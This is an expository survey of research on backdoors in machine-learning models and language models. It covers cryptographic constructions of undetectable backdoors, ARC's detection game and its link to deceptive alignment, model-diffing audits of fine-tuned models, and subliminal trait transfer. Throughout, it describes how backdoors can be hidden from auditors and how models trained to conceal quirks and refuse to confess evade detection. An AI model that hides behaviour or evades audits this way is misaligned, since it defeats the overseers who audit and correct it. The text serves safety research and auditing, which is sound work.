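Backdoors that a model acquires by generalizing from its training data may also lack other signs of planted backdoors. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) identified features of a model's internal activity that were common to several kinds of planted backdoor, but those features hardly responded to a backdoor acquired by generalization. The features that controlled the behavior were instead specific to its subject, Israel and text in Hebrew.

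## Proofs that a hidden backdoor can be impossible to find

Cryptographers have proved that no practical scanner can find some backdoors, though a better scanner might have caught the ones Microsoft's missed. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues gave the first such proofs in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022). They imagine a bank that hires an outside company to train a network that approves or rejects loans. The bank can measure the network's accuracy on past applications. But the company could build the network so that a tiny change to any application, such as a few dollars more or less in the amount requested, gets it approved. It could then sell these changes to customers.

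The proofs assume, as most cryptography does, that no computer can solve certain mathematical problems in a reasonable time. "Undetectable" therefore means that no efficient method can find the backdoor, where an efficient method is one whose running time stays manageable as the problem grows.

### A digital signature as a trigger

A digital signature is a number that shows who approved a message. The signer computes it with a secret key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. Someone who has only the public key cannot produce a valid signature for a new message, even after seeing many signed ones.

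Goldwasser and colleagues treat each input to the network as a message followed by a possible signature. They add a small circuit to the network that checks the signature with the public key. For practically every input the check fails, and the original network's answer stands. If the signature is valid, the circuit substitutes the answer the attacker wants. To trigger the backdoor, the attacker signs one part of an input and writes the signature into the rest, for instance into digits that nobody looks at closely.

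If the signature were 256 bits long and only one pattern were valid for each message, a random input would pass with a probability of about one in 10⁷⁷. A chip trigger that compares 256 bits with a stored pattern fires just as rarely, but an engineer who reads the circuit can find the pattern and set off the trojan. The signature-checking circuit contains only the public key, so an auditor could understand all of it, know that the network had a backdoor, and still be unable to trigger it. The XZ attacker's private key protected that backdoor in the same way.

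An auditor with black-box access can only submit inputs and read the answers. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, for any kind of network, no efficient black-box auditor can find even one input on which the original and backdoored networks differ. An auditor who can read the weights is better off, because the added circuit is visible in them. In *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) consider this circuit easy to discover by inspection.

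More training might not remove such a backdoor. The 2022 paper also proves that anyone can add one layer to a network to make an equivalent network that training cannot change, because each training step computes an adjustment of zero whatever the error measure. A buyer who tried to train the network would, however, notice that it had not changed.

### Hiding a backdoor from someone who reads the weights

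An auditor with white-box access has all the weights and the training data. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors* extends its proof to such auditors for only two simple learning methods. One of them, Random Fourier Features, uses a network with a single hidden layer, which computes

h(x) = sign(Σ wᵢ · cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ))).

The trainer draws the numbers gᵢ and bᵢ at random and keeps them fixed, so training sets only the weights wᵢ. A dishonest trainer uses the correct data and follows the same method, except that they draw the random numbers from a distribution with a hidden pattern. Someone who knows the pattern can add a fixed secret change to any input, which reverses the sign of every cosine and therefore the answer. Telling the doctored numbers from properly drawn ones would require solving a problem about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe is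 hard. The other method also uses one hidden layer of random weights, but its proof relies on a different hard problem.

This backdoor uses the same secret change for every input, so anyone who sees an input before and after the change can subtract one from the other and learn the secret. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) adds that outsiders can efficiently find changes that work even better than the attacker's without knowing the secret.

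Even if the company proved to the bank that it had run the agreed training program on the agreed data, the network could still contain the backdoor. Anyone who repeated the training with the same doctored random numbers would get the same network, so, as with XZ Utils, a successful reproduction would not reveal the backdoor. To prevent this, the bank would have to supply the random numbers itself or generate them jointly with the company. However, most networks adjust all their weights during training, and the 2022 paper left open whether a backdoor planted in the initial random weights could survive that.

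### What the attacker knows about an honest network

Bogdanov and colleagues extended the white-box proofs to networks with many layers, under three restrictions. The first layer must be random, stay fixed during training and compress its input. Later layers must roughly preserve the distances between the signals they receive. Inputs must be whole numbers within a limited range. The backdoor is a secret change that alters an input a lot but the output hardly at all. A picture-matching system, for example, might treat two different pictures as the same.

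No test can reliably find this backdoor, even with unlimited computing time, because an honestly trained network with a random first layer almost always has input changes that barely affect that layer's output. These changes are hard to find, so the dishonest trainer chooses one first and then draws random weights to fit it. The resulting network is nearly indistinguishable from an honestly trained one, but the attacker knows where the weak point is. In one experiment, the first layer compressed 100 numbers to 30. The planted change moved its output by about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰, while the best of three search methods found a change that moved it by 0.13.

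The guarantee limits how far a detector's detection rate can exceed its false positive rate. If the limit were 0.01, a detector with a false positive rate of 1% could find at most 2% of the backdoored networks. But for a first layer that compresses n numbers to m, the limit is roughly √(m/n), ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. That is about 0.57 for the team's demonstration network, which compressed 784 numbers to 256, so the proof offers an attacker little protection at that size. The guarantee also doesn't cover the very strong backdoors in the experiments, although the team thinks only impractically slow tests could detect them.

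Ordinary trained networks may also have exploitable weak points. Eggen and colleagues argue that image classifiers acquire them simply by learning to tell classes apart. They conjecture, but do not prove, that an auditor could not detect an attacker using these weak points.

### A secret that poisoned data cannot carry

Secret keys help an attacker who controls the weights or the random numbers, but *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that they do not help one who can only poison the training data. Any backdoor needs a rule that determines which inputs count as triggers. If the model learns this rule only from the labels on poisoned examples, a defender with equally many labeled examples can learn it by running the same training. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker's training fails as well.

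Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under the first rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. After training on 10,000 triggers, the attacker's models followed the rule on 86% to 94% of new lists, and the defender's models recognized triggers with 85% to 93% accuracy. Under the second rule, a list was a trigger if the sum of its numbers, each multiplied by a secret weight, left a remainder of at least 512 when divided by 1,024. The attacker's and defender's models both scored about 50%, the same as guessing, although the attacker's models had memorized most of their training examples.

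The defender in this argument needs representative examples of the trigger, and an auditor who suspects an unknown backdoor has none. A trigger-reconstruction tool can sometimes supply them. When the trigger required several phrases to appear together, the tool's examples were good enough for up to eight phrases, but most attempts failed with ten. The argument also covers only working out the trigger rule, not noticing that a network has a backdoor.

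### A game in which the defender judges one input

The 2022 proofs rule out static detection of certain backdoors, but a defender may not need to find a backdoor in advance. It may be enough to recognize the trigger when it arrives. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, ARC's paper on the subject, study this kind of dynamic detection as a game:

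1. The attacker chooses how inputs are distributed and picks an original function f, which answers yes or no, from a known class F. The class might be all networks of a certain design.
2. Chance picks the trigger x* from the chosen distribution.
3. The attacker picks a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must disagree with f on x* but may disagree on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with an ordinary random input or f* with x*. The defender sees the whole function and the input, and must tell which pair it is.

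A defender who just guesses wins half the time. Step 2 picks the trigger at random, which gives the defender a chance to do better. If the attacker could choose the trigger, they could take two functions that differ on one input and call either one the original, and the defender couldn't tell from the functions which was which.

### How a defender with unlimited time wins

Christiano and colleagues prove that a defender with unlimited computing time can win almost every game if and only if ε is small compared with 1/VC(F). The best achievable chance of winning is

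max(½, 1 − Θ(VC(F) · ε)),

where Θ stands for a constant factor that the theorem does not specify.

VC(F), the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, measures how flexible a class of functions F is. It is the size of the largest set of inputs on which functions in F can produce every possible pattern of yes and no answers. The class of rules "yes if x is at least t" has VC dimension 1. A single input can get either answer, depending on the threshold t, but with inputs 3 and 7, any threshold that gives yes for 3 also gives yes for 7. Rules that compare a weighted sum of nine numbers with a threshold have VC dimension 10. According to ARC, the VC dimension of a neural network is similar to its number of weights.

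The winning strategy combines distillation with ensembling. The defender runs the suspect function on a random sample of inputs, trains a copy on the outputs, and uses the copy to predict the output for the input in question. The defender repeats this many times with fresh samples and raises an alarm if the majority prediction differs from the suspect function's output. The samples seldom include an input on which f* differs from f, so the copies learn to behave like f. Each sample has to be large enough to learn from but small enough to miss the backdoor.

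Suppose the VC dimension is 10 and ε is one in 100,000. The proof uses samples of about 1/(5ε), or 20,000 inputs. Each sample has an 18% chance of including an input on which the functions differ, so the backdoor doesn't affect most copies. With enough votes, the defender loses at most about 0.15% of the time (3 × 10/20,000). The guarantee weakens quickly as ε grows.

| Share of inputs on which f* may differ (ε) | Inputs per sample | Upper limit on the defender's chance of losing |
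|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 20,000 | 0.15% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 200 | 15% |
| 1 in 100 | 20 | No useful limit |

If ε is at least 1/VC(F), the attacker can make the backdoor undetectable. Roughly, when VC(F) is 10, the attacker picks ten inputs on which the class can produce any pattern of answers, makes them equally likely, and reverses the answer on one. The other nine answers give no information about the tenth, so the defender can only guess.

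### How a defender with limited time loses

The learning method in this proof takes exponential time, but the same strategy is efficient for classes that a computer can learn efficiently. Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing for Boolean circuits of moderate size, which ARC considers about as expressive as neural networks.

The attacker starts with a function whose yes-or-no answers look random to anyone without a secret key. The backdoored version reverses the answer only on the trigger. The attacker then rewrites both versions using indistinguishability obfuscation, a technique that hides which of several equivalent programs was the original. Given the program and its answer to one input, the defender cannot tell whether that answer is the original or its opposite.

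The two functions differ on only one of the 2ⁿ possible n-bit inputs. This fraction is far below 1/VC(F) for large n, so a defender with unlimited time would almost always win. The program contains all the information the defender needs, but extracting it takes too long. According to Bogdanov and colleagues, known obfuscation methods are far too slow for practical use.

Some classes allow a much faster defense than training copies. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no questions to an input and gives an answer at the end of each branch. A branch with 30 questions applies to one random input in 2³⁰, so in a tree with 1,000 branches, at most about one random input in a million ends on a branch that long. If a backdoor changes very few answers, its trigger must fall on a long branch in either the original tree or the altered one. A random trigger is unlikely to fall on a long branch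 in the original, so the defender can run the tree once on an input and raise an alarm if the branch is unusually long. ARC's researchers call such defenses mechanistic because they examine how the function reaches its answer.

Looking for rarely used parts does not always work, as a formula found by Thomas Read shows. Its inputs, x₁ to xₙ, are each 0 or 1, and it agrees with the rule "xₙ and xₙ₋₁ are both 1" except when xₙ is 0 and all the others are 1. With 30 inputs, the exception is one case in about a billion. Yet every gate receives each possible combination of its inputs at least one time in eight, and every internal signal takes each of its values at least a quarter of the time. MERO, the chip-testing method that excites rare signals, would therefore have none to excite. Rewriting the formula in a simpler form exposes the exception, but an auditor would have to know to do that.

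A defender may also be able to bypass a backdoor without detecting it (Goldwasser, Shafer et al., 2024, *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*). Suppose a program adds numbers but gives wrong answers for a random 15% of questions. To compute x + y, the user can pick a random number u, ask for x + u and y − u, and then ask for the sum of the two answers. All three answers are right about 61% of the time, so a majority vote over many choices of u almost always gives the correct sum. The attacker cannot target a particular question because the program never receives it. This method works only when the correct answers have a known structure. The paper covers tasks such as those where the truth is close to a linear or polynomial function, but no comparable formula describes good answers from a language model.

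### The analogy with a model that behaves well only in training

ARC studied these games because it sees backdoors as analogous to deceptive alignment. In this analogy, f is a model that behaves well everywhere and f* is one that behaves well only in training. The attacker corresponds to the training process, which is a worst-case assumption.

If the deceptive model differed from the well-behaved one on a share of inputs much larger than 1/VC(F), training would encounter and correct the differences, provided training data grows in proportion to the number of weights. At first glance, then, ε should be small enough for the defender to win under the theorem about unlimited defenders.

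ARC doubts that the winning strategy, voting, would work against a deceptive model. Voting works because the trigger is random and the copies probably never encounter it. A deceptive model's trigger would depend on its own reasoning about whether it was being tested. Copies trained from scratch might develop the same reasoning and all vote for the bad answer. Other ways of favoring "normal" functions have a similar problem, because training may itself favor deception.

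The impossibility results are also hard to apply to a network that nobody tampered with. They show that no efficient method catches every backdoor someone could construct, but not whether, or how often, ordinary training produces such backdoors. The strongest constructions require someone to choose the random numbers, the weights or the function using a secret key, and nobody holds such a key in ordinary training. Kaneko's argument suggests that ordinary training could not easily learn a trigger rule as well hidden as a digital signature, although the formal result covers only poisoned data. A deceptive model's trigger also could not be as rare as a valid signature, because it would have to occur when people used the model.

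Later proofs about language models have the same limitation. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) proves that, under cryptographic assumptions, filters cannot always recognize harmful prompts. It calls the models in its main proof "contrived and deliberately pathological", and other proofs in the paper assume a model that cooperates with malicious users.

Even a network that uses no cryptography can be hard to understand. ARC thinks ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything as precise as its obfuscated circuit, but notes that researchers already struggle to understand most trained networks. An auditor may therefore fail in practice even when nobody has proved that failure is inevitable.

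Defenders can also keep the training data and examine the model while it trains, which the game does not allow. In the obfuscated circuit, a defender who knew the attacker's secret key could easily recognize the trigger, and ARC hopes that records of training could similarly help against deceptive alignment. ARC proposes variants of the game in which the defender can see every step of the attacker's computation. In practice, researchers could look for the point in training at which the backdoor appears, as ARC's Jacob Hilton suggested in his talk.

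## Comparing a network with an earlier version of itself

A trained network has no blueprint to check it against, but it usually has an earlier version. Developers pretrain a language model, fine-tune it into an assistant and then release updates. An auditor who trusts one version can focus on what changed in the next, much as programmers review only the changed lines of a program. Researchers call this model diffing. The forum glossary entry *Model Diffing* traces the phrase to an article on the views of Chris Olah, who studies the inner workings of networks at Anthropic.

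Fine-tuning takes far less computation than pretraining, so it should change only part of what the network does. But it can change every weight slightly, and a list of the changes could then be as long as a list of all the weights. Researchers therefore mostly run both versions on the same text and compare their internal activity or outputs.

### Traces on unrelated text

Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, gave both versions of a model 10,000 samples of ordinary web text. They recorded the activity h in the middle layer at each of the first five tokens and computed, for each position j,

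δⱼ = average over texts of (hⱼ after fine-tuning − hⱼ before).

The web text had nothing to do with the fine-tuning, so δ might have been noise. To interpret it, the team inserted it into a prompt that makes a model repeat a word, and noted which words came out. They also added a multiple of δ to the model's activity while it answered ordinary requests. One model had been fine-tuned to express a love of cats. With δ added, it responded to a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist by writing about coffee for cat lovers.

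The team tried this on 33 test models with 1 billion to 32 billion weights. Twenty had learned false facts, such as a wrong way to bake cakes, from invented documents. Six had been trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice. Another six had been trained to keep a word secret in a game, and one to express a love of cats. Depending on the kind of model, 20% to 80% of the top 20 words related to the fine-tuning.

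An auditing agent based on GPT-5 then had to work out what each model had been trained on by sending a limited number of prompts to both versions. Another model graded its answer from 1 to 5, where 2 meant roughly the right subject and higher grades required specific details.

| Information given to the agent | Prompts allowed | Grade 2 or higher | Grade 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
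| Activity differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Ordinary answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The agent learned more from the differences than from 50 prompts, though it usually identified only the subject correctly and got the details wrong. The model that favored cats is an especially useful case because its training data consisted entirely of numbers, so an audit of the data would have found no mention of cats.

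### Test models that are too easy to audit

The trace was strong because the training data was narrow. If every example is about baking, a network can reduce its error by favoring baking in every context. To test this explanation, the researchers replaced the component of the fine-tuned model's activity along δ with the same component from the earlier version. All three models they tried got worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents, and two got better at predicting ordinary text.

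The team then mixed ordinary web text into the 40,000 fine-tuning documents. Adding just 4,000 ordinary documents weakened the trace considerably, and with 40,000 the agent no longer averaged above grade 2. The added text also made the models, especially the Llama model, learn the false facts less well. Ordinary training of a chat model, which uses varied data, left little or no trace.

Researchers often test auditing tools on narrowly trained models, which Minder and colleagues warn may be unrealistically easy to audit. The random cell swaps on the 28 nm chip similarly made the inspectors' results look too good. A tool that succeeds on a model trained only on cake recipes may fail on one that learned an unwanted behavior from a few examples among millions.

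The team recommends mixing in as much unrelated data as possible, but that can create other problems. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that careless training can also make a test model harder to audit. They examined 19 small models with planted quirks. The better a model had kept its general knowledge, the more often a simple reading of its internal activity revealed the quirk (the rank correlation was 0.76). Some models had become worse at conversation after their developers mixed in chat data, so Wang and colleagues advise against adding it arbitrarily. They prefer to train the quirk first and then average the new weights with the old:

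W = (1 − q)·W_old + q·W_new.

With q = 0.7, for example, the model keeps 70% of each change. Minder's team had mostly tested web text rather than chat data, so the two results don't directly contradict each other.

The method of planting a behavior also matters in larger models. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) planted 14 behaviors, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, in versions of Llama 3.3 with 70 billion weights, and trained the models not to confess. A Claude Haiku 4.5 agent then made ten guesses about each model. With its best tool, which did not look inside the model, the agent identified more than 80% of the behaviors planted with invented documents. The tool helped much less with behaviors planted through example conversations, and its benefit largely disappeared when the developers had also used the stronger method of training against confession.

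### Comparing what two versions would say next

A trace can also appear in a model's outputs, even if it is too weak to change what the model writes. Before choosing a token, a language model gives every token v in its vocabulary a score ℓ. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, computed the change in each score after a piece of text x:

Δᵥ(x) = ℓᵥ(x) after fine-tuning − ℓᵥ(x) before.

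At each position, the method kept the 100 tokens whose scores had risen most, then counted how often each token appeared in these lists. About 1,000 texts of 30 tokens each were enough. The method found more relevant words than Minder's on models trained with diluted data, even when two-thirds of the documents were ordinary text.

The team also tried the method on a version of Llama 3.3 with 70 billion weights, which other researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what AI reward models prefer, and then to hide them. A reward model scores another model's answers during training. One of the beliefs was that reward models like recipes that contain chocolate, even when it is inappropriate. The method found words related to at least a third of the beliefs, including "chocolate" and the programming language "Kotlin". With Spanish or multilingual text, it also found color words, which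 matched a belief about answers in Spanish. In an earlier contest on the same set of beliefs, not every team uncovered the hidden objective, even after tens of hours of work.

These results are a good start for an audit, but a third is not quite a detection rate, because the researchers had the list of beliefs and could match words to it. An auditor who saw "chocolate" would know where to look but not what was wrong, and general words such as "math" and "Tech", which the team also counted, would be little help. The search also depends on the text used. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) describes two methods that compared a model's answers to 1,000 prompts with those of its earlier version. Both missed a hidden assumption that the user was a woman, because it rarely affected the answers to those prompts.

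Rare triggers make the task harder still. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) planted five kinds of backdoor in a model with four billion weights and compared several diffing methods. The best method subtracts the old weights from the new and finds the directions in which the difference pushes the model's activity most strongly. It then estimates how the remaining layers would turn each direction into words. In 11 of 12 settings, a word related to the hidden behavior was among the first ten words. As in the previous test, the researchers knew which word to look for.

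Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained a control for each backdoor, using the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. One method had seemed to discover triggers, often ranking them first or second among all tokens, but it ranked them just as high in the controls. It was detecting words in the fine-tuning data, whether or not they triggered anything, so an auditor would still have to test each candidate. They also built backdoors meant to evade particular methods, and no method withstood every kind of evasion.

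### One dictionary for two models

The methods so far produce lists of words. A crosscoder instead tries to list the concepts that two models share and those that only one of them has. It extends the sparse autoencoder, which describes a model's activity with a large dictionary of features. In a crosscoder, feature j has a single strength fⱼ for both models on a given text, but each model has its own direction dⱼ for that feature. Leaving out constant terms, the crosscoder learns to approximate

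h_base ≈ Σ fⱼ · dⱼ,base

h_chat ≈ Σ fⱼ · dⱼ,chat

with only a few features active at a time. If a feature's direction has length zero in the base model, the feature seems to exist only in the chat model. Researchers place each feature on a scale from 0 to 1:

½ · (1 + (|d_chat| − |d_base|) / max(|d_chat|, |d_base|)).

Equal lengths give 0.5, which suggests a shared feature, while a base length of zero gives 1.

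Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* that this scale can mislead. They compared the raw and chat versions of Gemma 2, a Google model with two billion weights. A standard crosscoder found 3,176 features that seemed new in the chat model, but most of them also existed in the raw one.

The errors had two causes. Standard training penalizes long directions, so a feature that matters only a little in the base model can shrink to zero there. A crosscoder can also represent the same concept with one feature in the chat model and a combination of others in the base model. The team detected both kinds of error by measuring how much each supposedly new feature helped explain the base model's activity, since a truly new feature should hardly help.

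Most of the false discoveries disappeared when the researchers dropped the penalty and kept only a fixed number of the strongest features. The new features included some that responded to requests for harmful instructions or to false statements by the user. But the crosscoder still left out much of what made the chat model behave differently, and it could not distinguish a new concept from an old one the model had begun to use in new situations. The team studied only the middle layers of small models.

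A backdoor can also be hard to distinguish from other real changes. In work on sleeper agents published in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series of interpretability research, a crosscoder found the features for the hidden behavior but could not separate them from many unrelated differences. Some newer designs are meant for narrow fine-tuning. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) reports a test on two identical copies of a model, where any difference the method found would be false. The controls in the backdoor study are a harder test because they contain real but harmless changes.

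### What both versions contain

Whatever both versions contain cancels out in the comparison. If the earlier model's activity is c + b, where b comes from a backdoor, and fine-tuning adds t, then

(c + b + t) − (c + b) = t.

An auditor who sees t learns nothing about b, though fine-tuning might change b slightly, which could leave a trace. The microscope comparison has the same weakness, since it assumes that the blueprint is clean. Researchers who compare networks usually state this assumption. Petrowitsch and colleagues assume a benign base model, and *Detecting Trojaned DNNs via Spectral Regression Analysis* (2026) assumes that the first version was trained only on fully trusted data.

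Looking for a backdoor by comparing a large language model with an earlier version of itself assumes that the earlier version is clean. That is a strong assumption, because as few as 250 poisoned documents in the pretraining text were enough to plant a simple backdoor, and every later version could inherit it.

An auditor with access to the developer's records could go back further and compare snapshots saved during training. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) reports that Anthropic used model diffing to track how Claude Sonnet 4.5 became more aware of being evaluated as it was trained. But earlier snapshots differ more from the finished network, and before training the weights are random, so the difference is everything the network has learned.

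Auditors can instead compare the suspect model with one from a different developer. Jiralerspong and Bricken did this with crosscoders that reserve some features for each model. They compared Alibaba's Qwen3 with Meta's Llama 3.1, each with eight billion weights, and found a feature in Qwen for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party and one in Llama for American exceptionalism. Amplifying or suppressing the Qwen feature changed how the model answered politically sensitive questions. In an artificial test with known differences, their design found more of the differences than a standard crosscoder but usually raised more false alarms. They consider the extra false alarms acceptable for safety work, but these are harder to justify when the models differ in thousands of harmless ways and someone has to review each one.

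### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Diverse double-compiling, the compiler check described earlier, works if the second compiler does not share the first one's backdoor. A second network is likewise a useful check only if it did not acquire the same hidden behavior. A network with a different developer and starting weights seems unlikely to share the behavior, but networks often learn from text that other networks wrote and could acquire it that way.

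In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pass on a trait through data that has nothing to do with it. They called this subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

1. Tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats, then ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
2. Discard any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
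3. Fine-tune a "student" model on the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats.
4. Ask the student to name its favorite animal.

The student often names cats. Cloud's team found the effect in several OpenAI models and in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, but mostly when the teacher and student came from the same base model.

They explained this with an argument about shared starting weights, which is easiest to see when the teacher itself has been fine-tuned. Suppose that both models start from weights θ, and that fine-tuning changes the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. If J describes how each output responds to each weight, the teacher's outputs change by about JΔ. A small training step that brings the student's outputs closer to the teacher's then moves its weights in the direction JᵀJΔ. The overlap between this step and the teacher's own change is

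Δ · JᵀJΔ = |JΔ|²,

which is never negative. The student therefore moves toward the teacher, or at least not away from it, whatever data they use. A student with different starting weights has a different J, so the argument does not apply.

In later experiments, a shared origin mattered a great deal, but the results conflict on whether it is essential. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes a Qwen model that was prompted to love cats and wrote a million lists of numbers. A Qwen student trained on these lists named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers, while a Llama student did so in only a few percent, up from none in 1,000 answers before training. *Beyond Owls* (2026) found that a Qwen teacher could pass on skill at counting letters to a Qwen student, but a Nemotron student scored 9.5%, about the same as its control's 9.3%.

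Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, varied the shared properties one at a time, mostly in small models with 160 million weights. They measured the share of students that came to favor the teacher's animal more than any control student did. By chance, this share would seldom have exceeded about 4%.

| What teacher and student shared | Students above every control | Typical gain among those students |
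|---|---|---|
| Everything | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights, but not the order of the training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Order of the training data, but not the starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Neither, and a different design (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

The gains are percentage-point increases in the probability of naming the animal. The effect was small but clearly present in models without a common origin. These results count against the argument in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) that shared starting weights are required. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers a more moderate explanation, that the internal direction for a trait is partly specific to each model, so another model picks up less of it.

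The effect is also fragile. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen students with LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights alone. The effect was strongest for add-ons of intermediate size and disappeared when they trained all the weights, although Tang and colleagues did get it with full fine-tuning in a small model. It also depended on the prompt. The standard introduction used in training worked much like a trigger, although nobody had planted one. One student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the prompt began with that introduction, but in only 12.9% without any introduction, which is close to the 8.9% before training.

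Lists of numbers are an extreme case, and other kinds of training data carry more information about the teacher's preferences. Tang and colleagues cite two 2026 studies in which preferences passed between model families through filtered ordinary text. They also used a common training method in which the student learns from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, and a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. This happened partly because the teacher gives words for bears a higher probability even when they don't appear in the text.

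A model from another developer is therefore a better check than a model related to the suspect one, but different starting weights do not guarantee independence. Both models may have been trained on the same poisoned web pages, or one may have been trained on the other's answers. The same concern applies when a developer tries to replace a suspect model by training a new one on its filtered outputs. Starting from an unrelated model would be safer, and getting the training data from elsewhere would be safer still.

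## Rare behavior and concealment that nobody planted

In the chip and software cases, a person chose where to hide the component and could adapt to the defenders' methods. That is why the chip tests did much worse once an optimizer picked the trojans. Ordinary training involves no such person, and researchers disagree about whether security engineers' experience still applies. They therefore also disagree about which of the earlier detection rates an auditor of trained networks should expect.

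### Is training like an attacker?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that advanced AI will almost certainly destroy humanity, often reasons from computer security. Pope (2023), in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, thinks this is a mistake. Pope's reason is that security is hard because an opponent studies the defense and responds to it, while the laws that govern how training changes a network's weights do not respond to what people do.

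If Pope is right, an imperfect method is still useful. An attacker who learns that a filter stops 99% of attacks will use the other 1%, but a training method that produces good behavior 99% of the time will keep doing so. The relevant chip result would then be TARMAC's 85.6% against random trojans, and its 24.8% against optimized ones would not matter much.

Pope also answers one of Yudkowsky's favorite examples. Evolution shaped people to seek out sugar and fat, and they ended up loving ice cream, which did not exist when their tastes evolved. Yudkowsky takes this as a warning that training for one thing can produce another. Pope replies that the mechanism is simple. Eating ice cream activates the brain's reward circuits, so people do it again. The lesson for developers is to avoid rewarding bad actions. Pope admits this is not easy, because the reward often comes from another trained network,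 and nobody knows exactly what that network rewards.

The opposing view starts from the security mindset. Schneier (2008), in *The Security Mindset*, recalls opening a toy ant farm that contained no ants, only a card for ordering some by mail. A friend was surprised that anyone would mail ants, but Schneier was interested that the company would send live ants to any address he wrote on the card.

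Yudkowsky explains why this habit of mind matters in *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional dialogue published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. His example is a program that accepts one kilobyte of input, which allows about 10²⁴⁰⁰ possible inputs, 10¹⁰⁰ of which make it misbehave. As with a 64-bit chip trigger, random testing would practically never hit a bad input, but someone who understands the program might construct one directly.

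In Yudkowsky's dialogue *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, one character concludes that security is hard because the opponent may be clever. The expert calls this almost right, but says that "what matters isn't so much the 'adversary' part as the optimization part." Any process that systematically selects for unusual states will find some that the designer never imagined. The sequel, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, applies the point to new kinds of systems under "potentially adverse optimization pressures".

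Training searches an enormous number of possible weight settings for those that score well, and it can arrive at one that scores well for the wrong reason without anyone intending it. Pope could reply that this search is neutral, since it favors bad behavior only where the examples or the rewards do. He also accepts that a model that already had bad aims would be an intelligent adversary, and that security methods would then be appropriate. The two sides therefore disagree about how likely training is to produce a deceptive model, not about how to treat one.

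The dialogue has a second lesson, which holds whoever is right about that. A merely careful programmer encrypts the file of users' passwords and hides the key. A programmer with a security mindset stores only a scrambled version of each password that nobody can convert back, so it matters much less if someone reads the file. Only the first design depends on a key staying hidden. An audit that relies on a model being unable to recognize tests has the same weakness.

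Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares rely on parables and analogies where a reader would expect evidence. Their complaint fairly describes the dialogue, which shows that a search can find rare failures but gives no evidence about what training actually finds.

### Forecasting failures from a small sample

If nothing selects for failures that tests miss, developers can predict them by extrapolating from a sample, as engineers do with rare breakdowns. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe a method for this, developed mostly at Anthropic, in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. Developers typically test a model on hundreds or thousands of questions, then release it to users who send billions a day, so a failure that never appeared in testing can still happen often in use.

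The method gets more information from each test question. A tester would normally ask a question once and note whether the answer was harmful. Jones and colleagues instead estimate the probability p that the question produces a harmful answer, either by asking it many times or by calculating how likely the model is to write a particular harmful text. A question that produces a harmful answer about once in 1,000 tries is then recorded as p ≈ 0.001 rather than as a pass.

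They convert each p into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p).

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, suggests that for many distributions the highest scores rise along a straight line as the sample grows. If ψ(n) is the score that only one question in n exceeds, then

ψ(n) = c + k · ln n.

The researchers fit the line's parameters, c and k, to the ten highest scores in the sample, then extend the line to the number of questions they expect in use.

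Suppose the riskiest 1% of questions produce a harmful answer at least once in 10⁶ tries, and the riskiest 0.1% at least once in 10⁴. The exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4, and under the formula it falls by another third each time the group of questions becomes ten times smaller. The riskiest 0.01% should then produce a harmful answer about once in 460 tries, the riskiest 0.001% about once in 60, and the riskiest 0.0001% about once in 15.

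A harmful answer can also become likely over many questions even if no single question is especially dangerous, just as a rare trigger becomes likely to fire over enough tests. If each of 100,000 questions had a one in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one would be about 63%.

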